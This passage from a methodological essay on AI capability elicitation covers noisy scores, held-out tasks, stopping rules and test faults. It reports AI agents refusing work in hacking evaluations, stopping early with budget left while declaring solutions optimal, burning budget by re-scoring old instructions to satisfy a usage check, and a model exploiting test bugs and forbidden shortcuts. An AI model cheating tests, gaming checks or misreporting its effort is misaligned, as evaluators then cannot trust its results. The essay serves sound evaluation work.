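ZayxShawn reports much better results for PACE, the betting test described earlier. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction so that one edit, removing it, would bring a large gain while many others would be useless. Of the changes greedy acceptance made, 30% to 42% did not improve accuracy on separate problems. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. In another experiment, no real gain was available. Greedy acceptance still made 13 to 21 changes per series, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points. PACE made fewer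 than one change per series, and accuracy held steady.

The two studies differ mostly in how much could be gained. ZayxShawn planted a gain of 57 to 74 points, which almost any test would detect, and an ordinary paired test did as well as PACE. Where there was nothing to gain, rejecting everything was the best policy. When ZayxShawn planted a smaller gain of about 18 points, PACE achieved 14 of them and greedy acceptance achieved all 18. Hu and Tang's improvements on TREC were even smaller and came in several steps, and a strict test on 16 questions misses most such steps. Both studies used small models, and ZayxShawn ran only three to five series per condition.

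The TREC result with McNemar's test shows how an evaluator could see a plateau where gains are still possible. Across eight series with the smaller model, the test accepted only two changes, so at least six series kept the starting instruction throughout. Their records were flat, yet greedy series from the same start gained almost 14 points on average.

### Fresh runs for the record holder

The evaluator can remove the effect of lucky runs by rerunning the record holder alongside each new setup and using only the new runs in the comparison. In the example, this adds 200 runs per attempt, doubling the number needed, and restores the 31% chance of detecting a 4-point gain. Averaging the new runs with the old ones would leave half of the excess in place. Rerunning the record holder only once also helps less than it seems to, because if it scores high by chance again, it remains the record holder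 for longer, and later attempts are compared with another inflated score.

An alternative that takes less compute is to compare every new setup with the starting setup. This comparison is unbiased because nobody chose the starting setup for its high score, but it shows only whether a new setup beats the starting one, not whether it beats the best one found so far.

Fresh runs on the same tasks do not remove all of the bias, because the record holder may happen to suit these 40 tasks. If the difference between two setups varies from task to task by 10 points, as assumed earlier, the best score among eight equally good setups exceeds their score on the wider population of tasks by about 3.8 points. New runs would remove about 3.2 of those points. In Hu and Tang's experiments, new runs would have removed very little, because nearly all of the luck was in the choice of questions.

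Fresh measurements can also harm the search itself. When Hu and Tang drew a new selection set in every round on TREC, the series accepted twice as many changes, and the share of accepted changes that were harmful rose from 25% to 39%. The final gain fell from 21.3 to 14.4 points. This was an exploratory test with three series per condition, and the difference in the harmful share could be due to chance.

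*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2024) mathematically analyses a simple algorithm that randomly changes a string of zeros and ones and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones before the first zero, and noise sometimes flips a digit before scoring. If the algorithm rescores its current string at every step, even very rare noise can make the search impractically slow, because one unlucky score lets a much worse string take over. If it keeps the first score, it tolerates far more noise, because a later string can truly reach the score that the earlier one got by luck. Near a plateau in elicitation, though, the remaining gains may be smaller than the amount luck added to the best score, and then no later setup can match that score without luck.

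An evaluator does not have to choose between these risks. Unlike the algorithm, the evaluator can save every setup and so reverse a mistaken swap. The evaluator can also keep building on the setup with the best score so far and use fresh runs to measure how large a gain is.

### Held-out tasks for the final claim

A held-out task set removes both kinds of luck from the final score. The evaluator sets some tasks aside before the search and runs both the starting setup and the chosen setup on them at the end. Hu and Tang tested this with 64 held-out questions, which took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a series with 16 selection questions had already used. Without this check, the reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average. The check removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error is still about as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points,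 and Hu and Tang estimate that resolving gains of a few points takes a few hundred questions.

In the running example, testing 40 new tasks with five runs under each of the two setups would take 400 runs and measure the gain with a standard error of 3.8 points. If the evaluator has only 40 tasks in total and holds out half, the standard error rises to 5.4 points, and only 20 tasks are left for the search. The check is also unbiased only the first time, because an evaluator who dislikes the result, goes back to the search and tests again on the same held-out tasks has started to select on them.

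An evaluator with several good setups can freeze a shortlist and use the new tasks both to choose among the setups and to score them. SIREN, the method Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, splits the new tasks many times. In each split, one part is used to weight the shortlisted setups and the other to score them, and the results are averaged across splits. The method's confidence intervals include the uncertainty from choosing. But its main experiments weight setups so evenly that two scoring 30% and 40% would get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The result is close to the shortlist's average, which understates the best setup. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should use weights that favor higher-scoring setups more strongly.

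Scoring the best setup on held-out data corrects an inflated best score, but it does not recover setups that the evaluator rejected because that score was too high. To recover those, the evaluator must make fresh comparisons during the search.

### Shrinking gains and requiring a minimum step

If no further runs are possible, the evaluator can shrink the measured gain toward zero. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) covers the case where true effects follow a normal distribution around zero. If the true gains have standard deviation τ and the measured gain has standard error SE, the best estimate of the true gain is the measured gain multiplied by τ²/(τ² + SE²). For example, if τ is 3 points and SE is 3.5 points, the factor is 0.42, and a measured gain of 6 points shrinks to 2.5.

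This removes the bias only if the assumed distribution is right. Most of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's series made things worse, so a distribution centred on zero would have made the estimates too high. Hu and Tang instead estimated the shrinkage from each series' own results. The average bias fell from 10.8 points to 0.7, but for individual combinations of model, task and method it still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The typical error was 10.7 points, nearly twice that of the check with 64 held-out questions.

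Another option is to count a new record only if it beats the old one by a minimum step. Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed this in *The Ladder* for machine-learning competitions, where participants can submit repeatedly and learn from the leaderboard. If a submission does not clear the step, the leaderboard repeats the old best score, so the participant learns almost nothing from small fluctuations. They tested the rule against an attack that submits random answers, keeps those that happened to score well and combines them by majority vote. An ordinary leaderboard reported a large improvement, although the combined answers were no better than chance on other data. With the Ladder, the gap between reported and true performance stayed small. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, where little overfitting had occurred, the rule produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

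Their guarantee is meant for large test sets. The error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions and n test items. For eight attempts on 40 tasks, that is about 50 percentage points before any constant factor. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The same problem would arise if several members of a team each kept their own record on the same tasks.

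In practice, Blum and Hardt set the step to one standard error of the paired difference, or 3.5 points in the example. In a fresh comparison, this lowers the chance of accepting an equally good setup from 50% to 16%, but it also lowers the chance of accepting one that is truly 4 points better from 88% to 56%. The step does not remove the bias in the accepted scores. Equally good setups accepted with the step show an average gain of 5.3 points, compared with 2.8 for those accepted without it. The step can even create a plateau, because an evaluator who keeps rejecting real 2-point improvements, and so never builds on them, will see no change in the best score.

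## How many attempts without gain are enough

Evaluators usually stop searching for a better score after a certain number of runs or attempts without gain. This number is their *patience*. For repeated runs of one setup, patience should grow with the number of runs already made. In the running example, the evaluator needs nearly twice as many additional runs as those already made. For new setups, ten attempts without a detected gain are usually too few. If each attempt had five runs per task, up to 62% of such attempts could still be useful.

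### Repeated runs and proportional patience

Suppose the model solves two new tasks out of the 40 each time the evaluator doubles the number of runs per task. That is 5 points of pass@k per doubling, exactly the margin. When the runs per task rise from N to N + a, the expected number of new solves is

2 × log₂((N + a)/N)

If new solves arrive at random around this rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−n), where n is the expected number of new solves. Going from 8 runs to 18 is more than a doubling, so the evaluator should expect 2.3 new solves and will see none about 10% of the time. Going from 64 to 74 is only a fifth of a doubling, so the chance of seeing none is 66%.

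| Runs per task so far | Chance that ten more bring no new solve | Further runs per task to expect three new solves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 15 |
| 20 | 31% | 37 |
| 64 | 66% | 117 |
| 200 | 87% | 366 |

The last column is always about 1.8 times the first. It uses three because a count that should average three is zero 5% of the time. In general, if each doubling of the runs solves r new tasks, the evaluator has to add 2^(3/r) − 1 times the runs already made. That is seven times as many when r is 1 and 0.7 times when r is 4. The evaluator can skip tasks already solved. With 12 tasks unsolved after 20 runs, the 37 further runs per task add up to 444 runs instead of 1,480.

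Each doubling of attempts adds a steady gain when success rates on the unsolved tasks are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, so that about as many tasks are solved in one run in 200 as in one in 100. Real curves often come close to this. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the relation between pass@k and k often follows an exponentiated power law, in which each doubling of k shrinks the negative logarithm of pass@k by the same factor. If that factor is 0.81 and pass@k starts at 50%, the next four doublings add 7.0, 6.4, 5.7 and 5.0 percentage points. Some curves fit poorly, such as one for a small Llama model on formal mathematics. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) notes that separate work found the same pattern in repeated attempts to get past models' safeguards. Fuzzing, which tests software on masses of generated inputs, offers a parallel.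 *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time.

The evaluator can estimate r from the number of tasks solved exactly once. At a steady rate, that number stays roughly constant at r/0.69, so the four in the example suggest 2.8 new tasks per doubling. *STADS* (2018), which applies the statistics of species discovery to fuzzing, uses the inverse of the Good–Turing estimate as the expected wait for the next discovery. With four tasks solved once, the expected wait after 200 runs is 50 more runs, up from the earlier five runs per task.

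Proportional patience fails if the evaluator restarts the count after every new solve and stops at the first long enough gap. Each restart adds another 5% chance of stopping too early. Over the ten doublings from one run per task to about a thousand, a model that keeps solving two new tasks per doubling will produce such a gap more than half the time. Choosing the starting point and the number of further runs in advance is safer. Even then, a stretch without new solves only shows that growth was slow during that period.

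More runs of the same setup also tend to repeat the same mistakes. *SWE-Trail* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on each software issue in a set. On issues the agent never solved, a single run covered 80% of the files it changed across all five. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. A question about the producer of the film *Blow Out* required two searches. The starting scaffold used the second search to repeat the question, and it never reached the right article in 128 runs. A revised scaffold searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly in 122 of 128 runs.

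### Bounding the share of useful setups

Let q be the share of attempts that would bring a gain of at least the margin, and let w be the test's power to detect such a gain. One attempt then leads to a detected gain with probability of at least q × w, and m independent attempts all fail to do so with probability of at most (1 − qw)^m. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper limit:

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/m))/w

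With a 5-point margin on the 40 tasks, and fresh runs of the starting setup for each comparison, the limits are:

| Attempts without a detected gain | 5 runs per task (power 42%) | 20 runs per task (power 89%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No limit | 50% |
| 10 | 62% | 29% |
| 30 | 23% | 11% |
| 100 | 7% | 3% |

Five attempts with five runs per task do not rule out further gains. Even if each of the five new setups added 5 points, the evaluator would miss all five gains about 7% of the time.

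A low upper limit on q can still leave many gains to find. *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) reports a search through scaffolds that the researchers planned to run for 300 generations but stopped after 72 because it showed no further meaningful gains. Even if all 72 generations had been independent attempts without a gain, and the test never missed one, the upper limit on q would still be 4%. That allows for about nine useful changes in the 228 generations they skipped.

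The number of new setups an evaluator tries before stopping should therefore also depend on how many more others might try. If an attacker could try ten more setups of the same kind, and the evaluator wants the chance that any of them is useful to be below 50%, then q, the chance that a single setup is useful, must be below 7%. Showing that q is this low takes about 50 attempts without a detected gain, at 20 runs per task.

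### More attempts or more runs per attempt

Suppose an evaluator has 16,000 runs and uses half for new setups and half for fresh runs of the starting setup. The evaluator could then try 40 new setups with five runs per task, five new setups with 40 runs per task, or something in between.

| Attempts × runs per task | Limit on q | Chance of a false gain if nothing works | Limit on q with a stricter threshold |
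|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 5 | 17% | 87% | None |
| 20 × 10 | 21% | 64% | 63% |
| 10 × 20 | 29% | 40% | 42% |
| 5 × 40 | 45% | 23% | 47% |

Many quick attempts do best in the second column, but its limits apply only if no attempt shows a gain. With 40 attempts at a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will probably show a gain by chance. The last column uses a stricter threshold that keeps the chance of any false gain in the whole series at about 5%. This reduces power so much that 40 quick attempts no longer limit q at all. With this threshold, about eight attempts of 25 runs each do best, with a limit of 41%.

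Retesting apparent gains works much better than a stricter threshold. The evaluator makes 40 attempts with five runs per task and repeats any comparison that shows a gain, using 20 fresh runs per task under each setup. If no attempt produces a real gain, about two will still appear to, and retesting them adds a fifth to the number of runs. A real 5-point gain passes both tests 37% of the time, so if no setup passes both, the limit on q is 19%. The chance of accepting a false gain anywhere in the series falls to about 10%.

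Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, followed a similar plan in three attempts to improve a small coding agent. Each attempt first screened two to five variants on 48 tasks, with two runs per task. The best variant then had to beat the unchanged agent on new tasks by at least 3.45 points, with a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025. The three winners had led their screens by 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 points. On the new tasks, the first two scored slightly below the unchanged agent. The third gained 4.1 points, but its p-value was 0.04, so it failed too.

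These three failures are weak evidence about whether the agent could improve. Before the third confirmation, Nguyen estimated that a test of its size would detect a gain of the required size about half the time. If all three changes had produced gains of that size, three such tests would have missed them all one time in eight. At the same power, it would take 11 failures to limit q to 50%, and each round used between 1,152 and 1,402 runs. The experiments had also used 479 of the 579 usable tasks, and 68 of the remaining 100 came from one code repository. An evaluator who wants each confirmation to hold for the wider population of tasks may run out of fresh tasks before running out of changes to test.

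### When attempts are not independent

The formula for q assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. In practice, evaluators often measure the starting setup once and compare every new setup with that score. If that score was high by luck, every later gain is harder to detect. Suppose ten new setups each truly add 5 points and are each run five times per task. With fresh runs of the starting setup for each comparison, the evaluator would miss all ten gains only 0.4% of the time. With one shared measurement of five runs per task, the evaluator would miss them all about 14% of the time, so ten attempts without a detected gain can't rule out, at the 95% level, even that all ten setups added 5 points.

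The remedy, as before, is to use more runs for the starting setup than for each new one. Here, pooling the ten fresh measurements does this without extra runs, giving a baseline of 50 runs per task. This raises the power from 42% to 62% and lowers the limit on q from 62% to about 42%. The comparisons still share a baseline, but its sampling error is now so small that the error rate rises only from 5% to about 6%.

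Bad luck in a shared baseline, by contrast, makes every variant look better. In Nguyen's first screen, all five variants beat the unchanged agent, but that agent had solved only 19 of 96 runs, its lowest total in three sessions on those tasks. The low baseline widened all five leads, so together they are weaker evidence than they appear that at least some of the variants helped.

The order of attempts matters too. If evaluators try their best ideas first, later attempts are less likely to help, and the limit on q is too high for them. In Hu and Tang's experiments, for example, good rewritten prompts became rare as the attempts continued. *BOXBOX* (2026) likewise found that continuing to revise an agent's scaffold did not reliably improve performance, though noise made it hard to tell which measured gains were real.

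Other searches improved late. In *MemoHarness* (2026), an agent for financial analysis was still finding useful changes at the eighth and ninth iterations, while scores on a nearly saturated programming benchmark stayed between 91% and 95%. Evaluators may also be poor judges of which ideas are best. In one of Nguyen's pilots, the best variant solved 7 of 15 tasks, but it then did worse than the unchanged agent in the screen.

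Variants of one idea count for less than separate ideas. Thirty independent attempts with 20 runs per task limit q to 11%. If the thirty attempts are instead three variants of each of ten ideas, and the variants of an idea always work or fail together, the evaluator has tested only ten ideas, and up to 26% of ideas could be useful.

Kim and colleagues examined all 40 scaffolds that one automated search had generated for an 8-billion-parameter model. On easy and medium questions, some matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter model with the starting scaffold. On hard questions, all 40 did worse than the larger model, however many runs the researchers allowed. Because the search wrote each scaffold after inspecting earlier ones, all 40 could have failed for the same reason. They are therefore weaker evidence than 40 independent failures, which would limit q to 7% before allowing for missed gains.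 The gap was also small. Within 128 runs, the two scaffolds the researchers selected for their main comparison solved 71% and 73% of the hard questions, against 78% for the larger model. Those percentages fit a set of 41 questions, on which the gap is two or three questions.

A record of failed ideas can make later attempts less repetitive. *MetaShare* (2026) compared searches that shared information about failures with searches that could keep retrying approaches already known to fail. Over 100 generations on 60 programming tasks, the searches that shared this information solved 24 to 27 tasks, and the others solved 21 or 22. These counts include tasks solved in any generation, so there may be no single scaffold that solves them all.

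### A new kind of method restarts the count

The limit on q applies only to attempts like those already made. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a search in which changes to the prompt and the order of operations repeatedly proved fragile. The agent running the search then tried a change that only added to the scaffold, and this became the best candidate of the run. The earlier failures gave almost no evidence about whether that change would work. A larger token budget also restarts the count of attempts without gain, because AISI showed that raising the cap changes the capability an evaluation measures.

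The evaluator then has to decide which kind of effort to try next. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared automatic scaffold revision with repeated runs under one scaffold, giving each method five runs per task. On 89 command-line tasks, three models averaged 68.2% with a single run. The average rose to 72.3% when the model itself picked the best of its five answers. Five rounds of revising the scaffold for the whole task set gave 67.4%. If tests could identify a correct answer, the score would be the share of tasks solved at least once, which was 82.0% for repeated runs and 79.0% for all the revised scaffolds together.

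The result was different on long games, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets detailed feedback. Revising the scaffold for each game beat repeated refinement under a fixed scaffold by 80% on one benchmark and 11% on another. So an evaluator who has given up on new scaffolds for short tasks should not assume they are useless for long ones.

Some attempts also appear useful only because they use more compute or suit the test tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that these two causes explain a large share of the gains from automatic scaffold revision in many settings. An evaluator who counts such gains will overestimate how often new ideas work, although extra compute can help an attacker just as much as a new idea.

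### Stopping rules from hyperparameter search

Machine-learning engineers face a similar decision when they tune *hyperparameters*, settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The idea of patience comes from training itself, where engineers stop when the error on separate validation data has not improved for a fixed number of steps. Evaluators still use fixed patience. *AdaPlanBench* (2026), a planning test, ends a run as a failure if the agent goes two turns in a row without uncovering a new constraint or producing a valid plan. An agent with a 30% chance of uncovering something new on each turn would uncover nothing in a given pair of turns about half the time.

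Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, proposed stopping when the possible remaining improvement is smaller than the noise in the evaluation. Their method uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far to predict the error at every untried setting, with a range of uncertainty. The method takes the highest plausible error of the best setting tried and subtracts the lowest plausible error anywhere in the search space. The difference is an upper limit on how much further search could reduce the error. The search stops once this limit is smaller than the standard error of the score, because the validation data could not reliably reveal an improvement that small.

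They compared the rule with fixed patience on 19 data sets, tuning random forests and XGBoost models for up to 200 evaluations. The last column shows how much lower the test error would have been, in relative terms, after the full search.

| Stopping rule | Time saved (random forest, XGBoost) | Improvement missed (random forest, XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 evaluations without gain | 84%, 84% | 3.1%, 5.1% |
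| 30 evaluations without gain | 69%, 67% | 2.2%, 2.6% |
| 50 evaluations without gain | 50%, 50% | 1.5%, 2.1% |
| Remaining gain below noise | 32%, 14% | 0.4%, 0.3% |
| The same with a looser threshold | 58%, 22% | 1.3%, 0.6% |

Much of the rule's advantage comes from stopping later. For random forests, the looser version saved slightly more time than a patience of 50 and missed slightly less improvement. The stronger argument against fixed patience is that the best value varies widely. On a set of neural-network benchmarks, a patience of 10 missed a 61% reduction in error on one data set and a 12% reduction on another. Makarova and colleagues found that the best value even changed between repetitions of the same search. Their own rule also failed at times. When they set a tolerance for the remaining gain, the true gap exceeded it in 10% to 20% of the searches that stopped.

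In *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, Wilson (2024) proposes stopping the search when the best solution found is probably within a tolerance ε of the optimum. The user chooses ε and δ, the acceptable risk that the solution falls outside that tolerance. The method draws many possible performance curves from the statistical model and counts how often the current best solution lies within ε of the optimum. The search ends when that share is high enough to keep the risk below δ.

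With a correct model and δ at 5%, between 96% and 100% of Wilson's searches ended within the tolerance. On one noisy problem, his stopping rule typically stopped after 23 evaluations, while a rule based on Makarova and colleagues' limit typically ran to the maximum of 128. But when the computer had to estimate the model's settings from the data, the success rate fell to 88% on one set of problems. On a standard test function called Hartmann-6 it was only 64%, because a third of the searches fitted too smooth a curve and settled on a local optimum.

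Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, object that both earlier rules lack theoretical guarantees, but Wilson does prove one that holds if the model is correct. Their own rule has a tighter bound on the remaining gain, but its guarantee also assumes that the statistical model could have produced the true curve. They add that most searches in practice still run until a fixed budget is used up.

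An evaluator can use these rules for the parts of a setup that lie on a scale, such as temperature, the number of retries or the token budget. Nearby values tend to give similar scores, so a model fitted to the tested values can help predict scores at untested ones. No such model exists for prompts and scaffolds that nobody has written, and the share of useful attempts, q, is a crude substitute for it. METR instead bases its stopping rule on what caused the remaining failures.

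The threshold also needs to change, because otherwise a noisy test would justify stopping early. With one run per task in the example, the score's standard error is 5.5 points, so the rule from Makarova and colleagues could end the search while a gain larger than the 5-point margin was still possible. The evaluator should instead compare the possible remaining gain with the margin, and add runs until the noise is well below the margin.

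Wilson recommends a large fixed budget as a backstop in case the model is wrong. Elicitation needs one too, because nobody can list all the untried ideas. If the budget runs out before q is low enough, the evaluator can report the limit reached, along with the number of attempts, the runs per task and the kinds of change tried.

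## Checking that the test setup is not what holds the score flat

With enough runs, an evaluator can show that a new prompt adds less than 5 points on the 40 tasks, but this doesn't explain why the score is flat.

A fault in the setup can make a false plateau look more certain. Suppose the grader rejects every answer on 10 of the 12 tasks that no run has solved. These tasks fail every time, so they add no run noise and make the interval narrower. They also dilute any gain, so a prompt that adds 5 points on the other 30 tasks raises the overall score by only 3.75. With 20 runs per task, the evaluator would then wrongly rule out a 5-point gain 18% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

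### Causes that more runs cannot reveal

| Cause | What the runs look like | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Token or turn cap | Runs end at the limit while the agent is still making progress | Continue those runs with a higher cap |
| Crash or scoring bug | Error messages, or correct answers marked wrong | Submit an answer known to be correct |
| Early submission | Runs end with most of the budget left | Tell the agent to continue |
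| Refusal | Apologies, or requests for a person to take over | Ask the developer for a version that refuses less |
| Missing feedback | The agent keeps building on a wrong answer | Tell it whether each answer is correct |
| Unsolvable task | No model ever succeeds | Follow a reference solution by hand |

Missing feedback is the easiest of these to overlook because nothing is broken, but in the study by McFadyen and colleagues it changed which curves levelled off.

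Faults in the test setup can lower scores substantially. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects documented cases. One bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, overly strict checks on numbers made Opus 4.5 look 17% worse. Researchers also raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.

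Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves simulated airline customers. They looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, especially those on which better agents did relatively worse. They found 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Some had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, and others had ambiguous instructions or errors in the database or grading. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks solved in all five runs was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. The average on the faulty tasks must therefore have been below 2%, so half of the test could hardly have shown any improvement.

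Deciding which tasks are faulty takes judgement. Another team had reviewed the same 50 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41. When they used GPT-5 to find the faulty tasks, it caught 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 they considered sound. An evaluator can use a model to list suspect tasks, but a person should confirm that each one is faulty before removing it.

Crashes can hide a gain or create a false one. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and file reading. A software fault crashed some runs, mostly with the two more structured scaffolds. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 14 points when crashes counted as failures and 28 points when crashed runs were excluded. On the easier questions, excluding them shrank the gap from 13 points to 3, since the simplest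 scaffold had looked best only because crashes lowered the others' scores. If long or difficult runs crashed more often, the remaining runs may be the easier ones, so the 28-point gap could be too high. Repairing the fault and rerunning the affected tasks would avoid this problem.

Evaluators often have to look at the transcripts to find refusals. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 hacking challenges. About 30% of one model's runs were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those runs, 95% of the model's messages were refusals, mostly entered through the tool for submitting answers. Other models worked for a while, then declared the task impossible or asked an absent user for help. All of these runs were scored as ordinary failures.

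A curve of score against budget can flatten because the model stops early. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, found that two models working on long security tasks stopped on their own with budget left in more than 90% of runs. When the software told the models to continue, they achieved more, although the gains shrank over time. Sometimes a model wrote that a goal was impossible and later reached it. When models stop on their own this often, raising the token cap affects fewer than a tenth of the runs, so the score will barely move even if the model could do much more with the extra tokens.

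### METR's procedure for sorting failures

METR's 2024 guidelines turn the reading of failed runs into a procedure. The evaluator first gives the model good tools and at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using those tools. The evaluator then runs it on a set of development tasks, separate from the final test, and sorts the causes of failure into three types:

| Type of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
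|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | The agent assumes that a person will finish the work | Fixes it wherever it appears, including in the final test |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on the development tasks, then lets remaining cases count as failures |
| Trade-off: easy to fix on one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treats it as spurious, or fixes the main cases on the development tasks and lets the rest count |

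A failure caused by a bug is always spurious. For failures caused by the model's own habits, METR suggests asking whether an attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct the mistake, and whether the mistake is consistently in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, the failure is spurious. METR counts it as a real weakness if the model sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need.

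The evaluator can stop after fixing all the spurious failures and dealing with every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important causes is enough. After the final test, the evaluator explains why each failed run failed, so that an outsider can check how the failures were sorted. The evaluator also declares that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. METR does not ask for a guarantee that no such way exists, because another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works.

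METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as described.

### What METR has done since

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 14 model evaluations between August 2024 and September 2026. Many of METR's results are *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

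In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read many failed runs and found both real failures and broken tasks. Removing seven problematic tasks raised the model's time horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, which is well within the original 95% interval. GPT-5's time horizon rose by the same percentage, so the broken tasks had not distorted the comparison between the two models. METR warns that the procedure is highly biased because METR looked for faults only in failed runs, so faults that let a wrong answer pass would have stayed in the results.

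METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) used a quicker check. After swapping its own scaffolds for two commercial ones, METR read the runs on tasks where the new scaffolds did much worse. Some had failed because the scoring code rejected correct answers containing spaces or line breaks. After rescoring those runs, METR found no significant difference between the scaffolds. One score curve still showed no clear plateau, so METR repeated that test with four times the token budget, and the result barely changed. These checks rule out several faults, but they don't establish a plateau without a margin and an upper limit on the gain. METR thinks prompts that discourage giving up early could bring moderate improvements.

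How cheating is scored can matter more than any of these faults. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. If a new setup makes a model more capable and more likely to cheat, a score that counts cheating as failure may stay flat.

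None of these reports tests whether an evaluator can gain much more after dealing with the top five causes of failure, so the number five is still a guess.

### Stopping by cause or by patience

Unlike patience, METR's rule depends on why the remaining runs failed. Reading failed runs to look for faults in the setup can take far less compute than testing new prompts. The starting setup in the example failed in 140 of its 200 runs. If the evaluator reads 60 of these failures, chosen at random, and finds no fault, then with 95% confidence faults caused at most five of the 140, and removing them would have added at most 2.5 points to the score. Ruling out a 5-point gain from a single new prompt takes 1,200 runs.

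That limit covers only faults the reader can recognise, and it does not show how many real failures a better scaffold might prevent. But if a fault blocks every attempt, a long series of failures will look like strong evidence of a plateau, so it makes sense to look for faults before counting attempts.

After repairing a fault, the evaluator has to rerun the starting setup too, or any gain from the repair will be attributed to the next prompt. Estimates can change a lot when only the test changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that moving to a new task suite and new evaluation software raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and for Opus 4.5 by 11%. Attempts that failed on the faulty test also shouldn't count towards patience, because some of them might have succeeded on a working one.

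### Agents that stopped looking

Experiments from 2026 show how much an agent can leave untried when it decides for itself that no further gain is possible. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote instructions for a smaller model that composed poems, and a judge with hidden preferences scored the poems. Each score used one unit of a fixed budget, and a separate test measured the quality of the final instructions. The researchers used five judges, repeated the runs several times, and tried budgets of up to 10,000 scores. The agent used a smaller share of the budget as the budget grew.

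Two simple changes together roughly doubled the final result at every budget. A longer prompt told the model that near-perfect results were possible and advised it to keep testing different ideas. A new scaffold started a fresh copy of the agent whenever the old one submitted its work, and gave the new copy a summary and all the earlier results. The prompt alone helped without using more of the budget. When GPT-5.5 did the same task with a budget of 1,000, the statement that near-perfect results were possible raised its result from 0.133 to 0.412 on its own.

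Pushing the agent to continue worked less well. In one version, the software answered every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually wrote that it had run out of ideas or that its solution was optimal, with more than half of its budget left on average. Another version refused to accept a final answer until the agent had used 95% of the budget. The agents then used up the budget by re-scoring old instructions in large batches, which an evaluator who checked only budget use would have missed.

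These experiments covered one unusual kind of task and relied mostly on one model. The improved scaffolds also used more tokens, about 2.4 times as many in one comparison, so part of the gain came from extra compute. The researchers knew that near-perfect results were possible. An evaluator cannot honestly tell a model this about a task that nobody has solved. Some other changes, including a long prompt urging the agent to really try, did not help. The results show that large gains can remain after an agent stops, but not how often this happens in other evaluations.

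### Positive controls

Laboratories check a test with a *positive control*, a sample that should give a positive result if the test works. An evaluator can do the same by making a change known to raise the score by about the margin. In the example, hints containing the full solutions to two tasks that the model never solves should raise the score by 5 points. If the model still fails those tasks, the fault probably lies in the tasks, the tools or the grader. Giving the model the solutions to all 12 unsolved tasks would show which of them the setup can score as solved.

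The control should go through the same comparison as a real attempt, with the same number of runs. With five runs per task, the comparison would miss a 5-point gain more often than not. If it misses a known gain, whether because of a fault or too few runs, it cannot support a plateau claim. Giving the model a full solution also makes success unusually easy, so a weaker hint is worth adding to many tasks, after its effect has been measured separately with plenty of runs.

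A control whose effect is much larger than the margin proves less. In an experiment published alongside its guidelines, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks. The test clearly detected the 26-point increase in success rate from OpenAI's post-training. METR's own work on prompts, tools and action selection added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. The 26-point gain shows that the setup was not blocking all improvement, but it does not show that the test could detect a 5-point gain.

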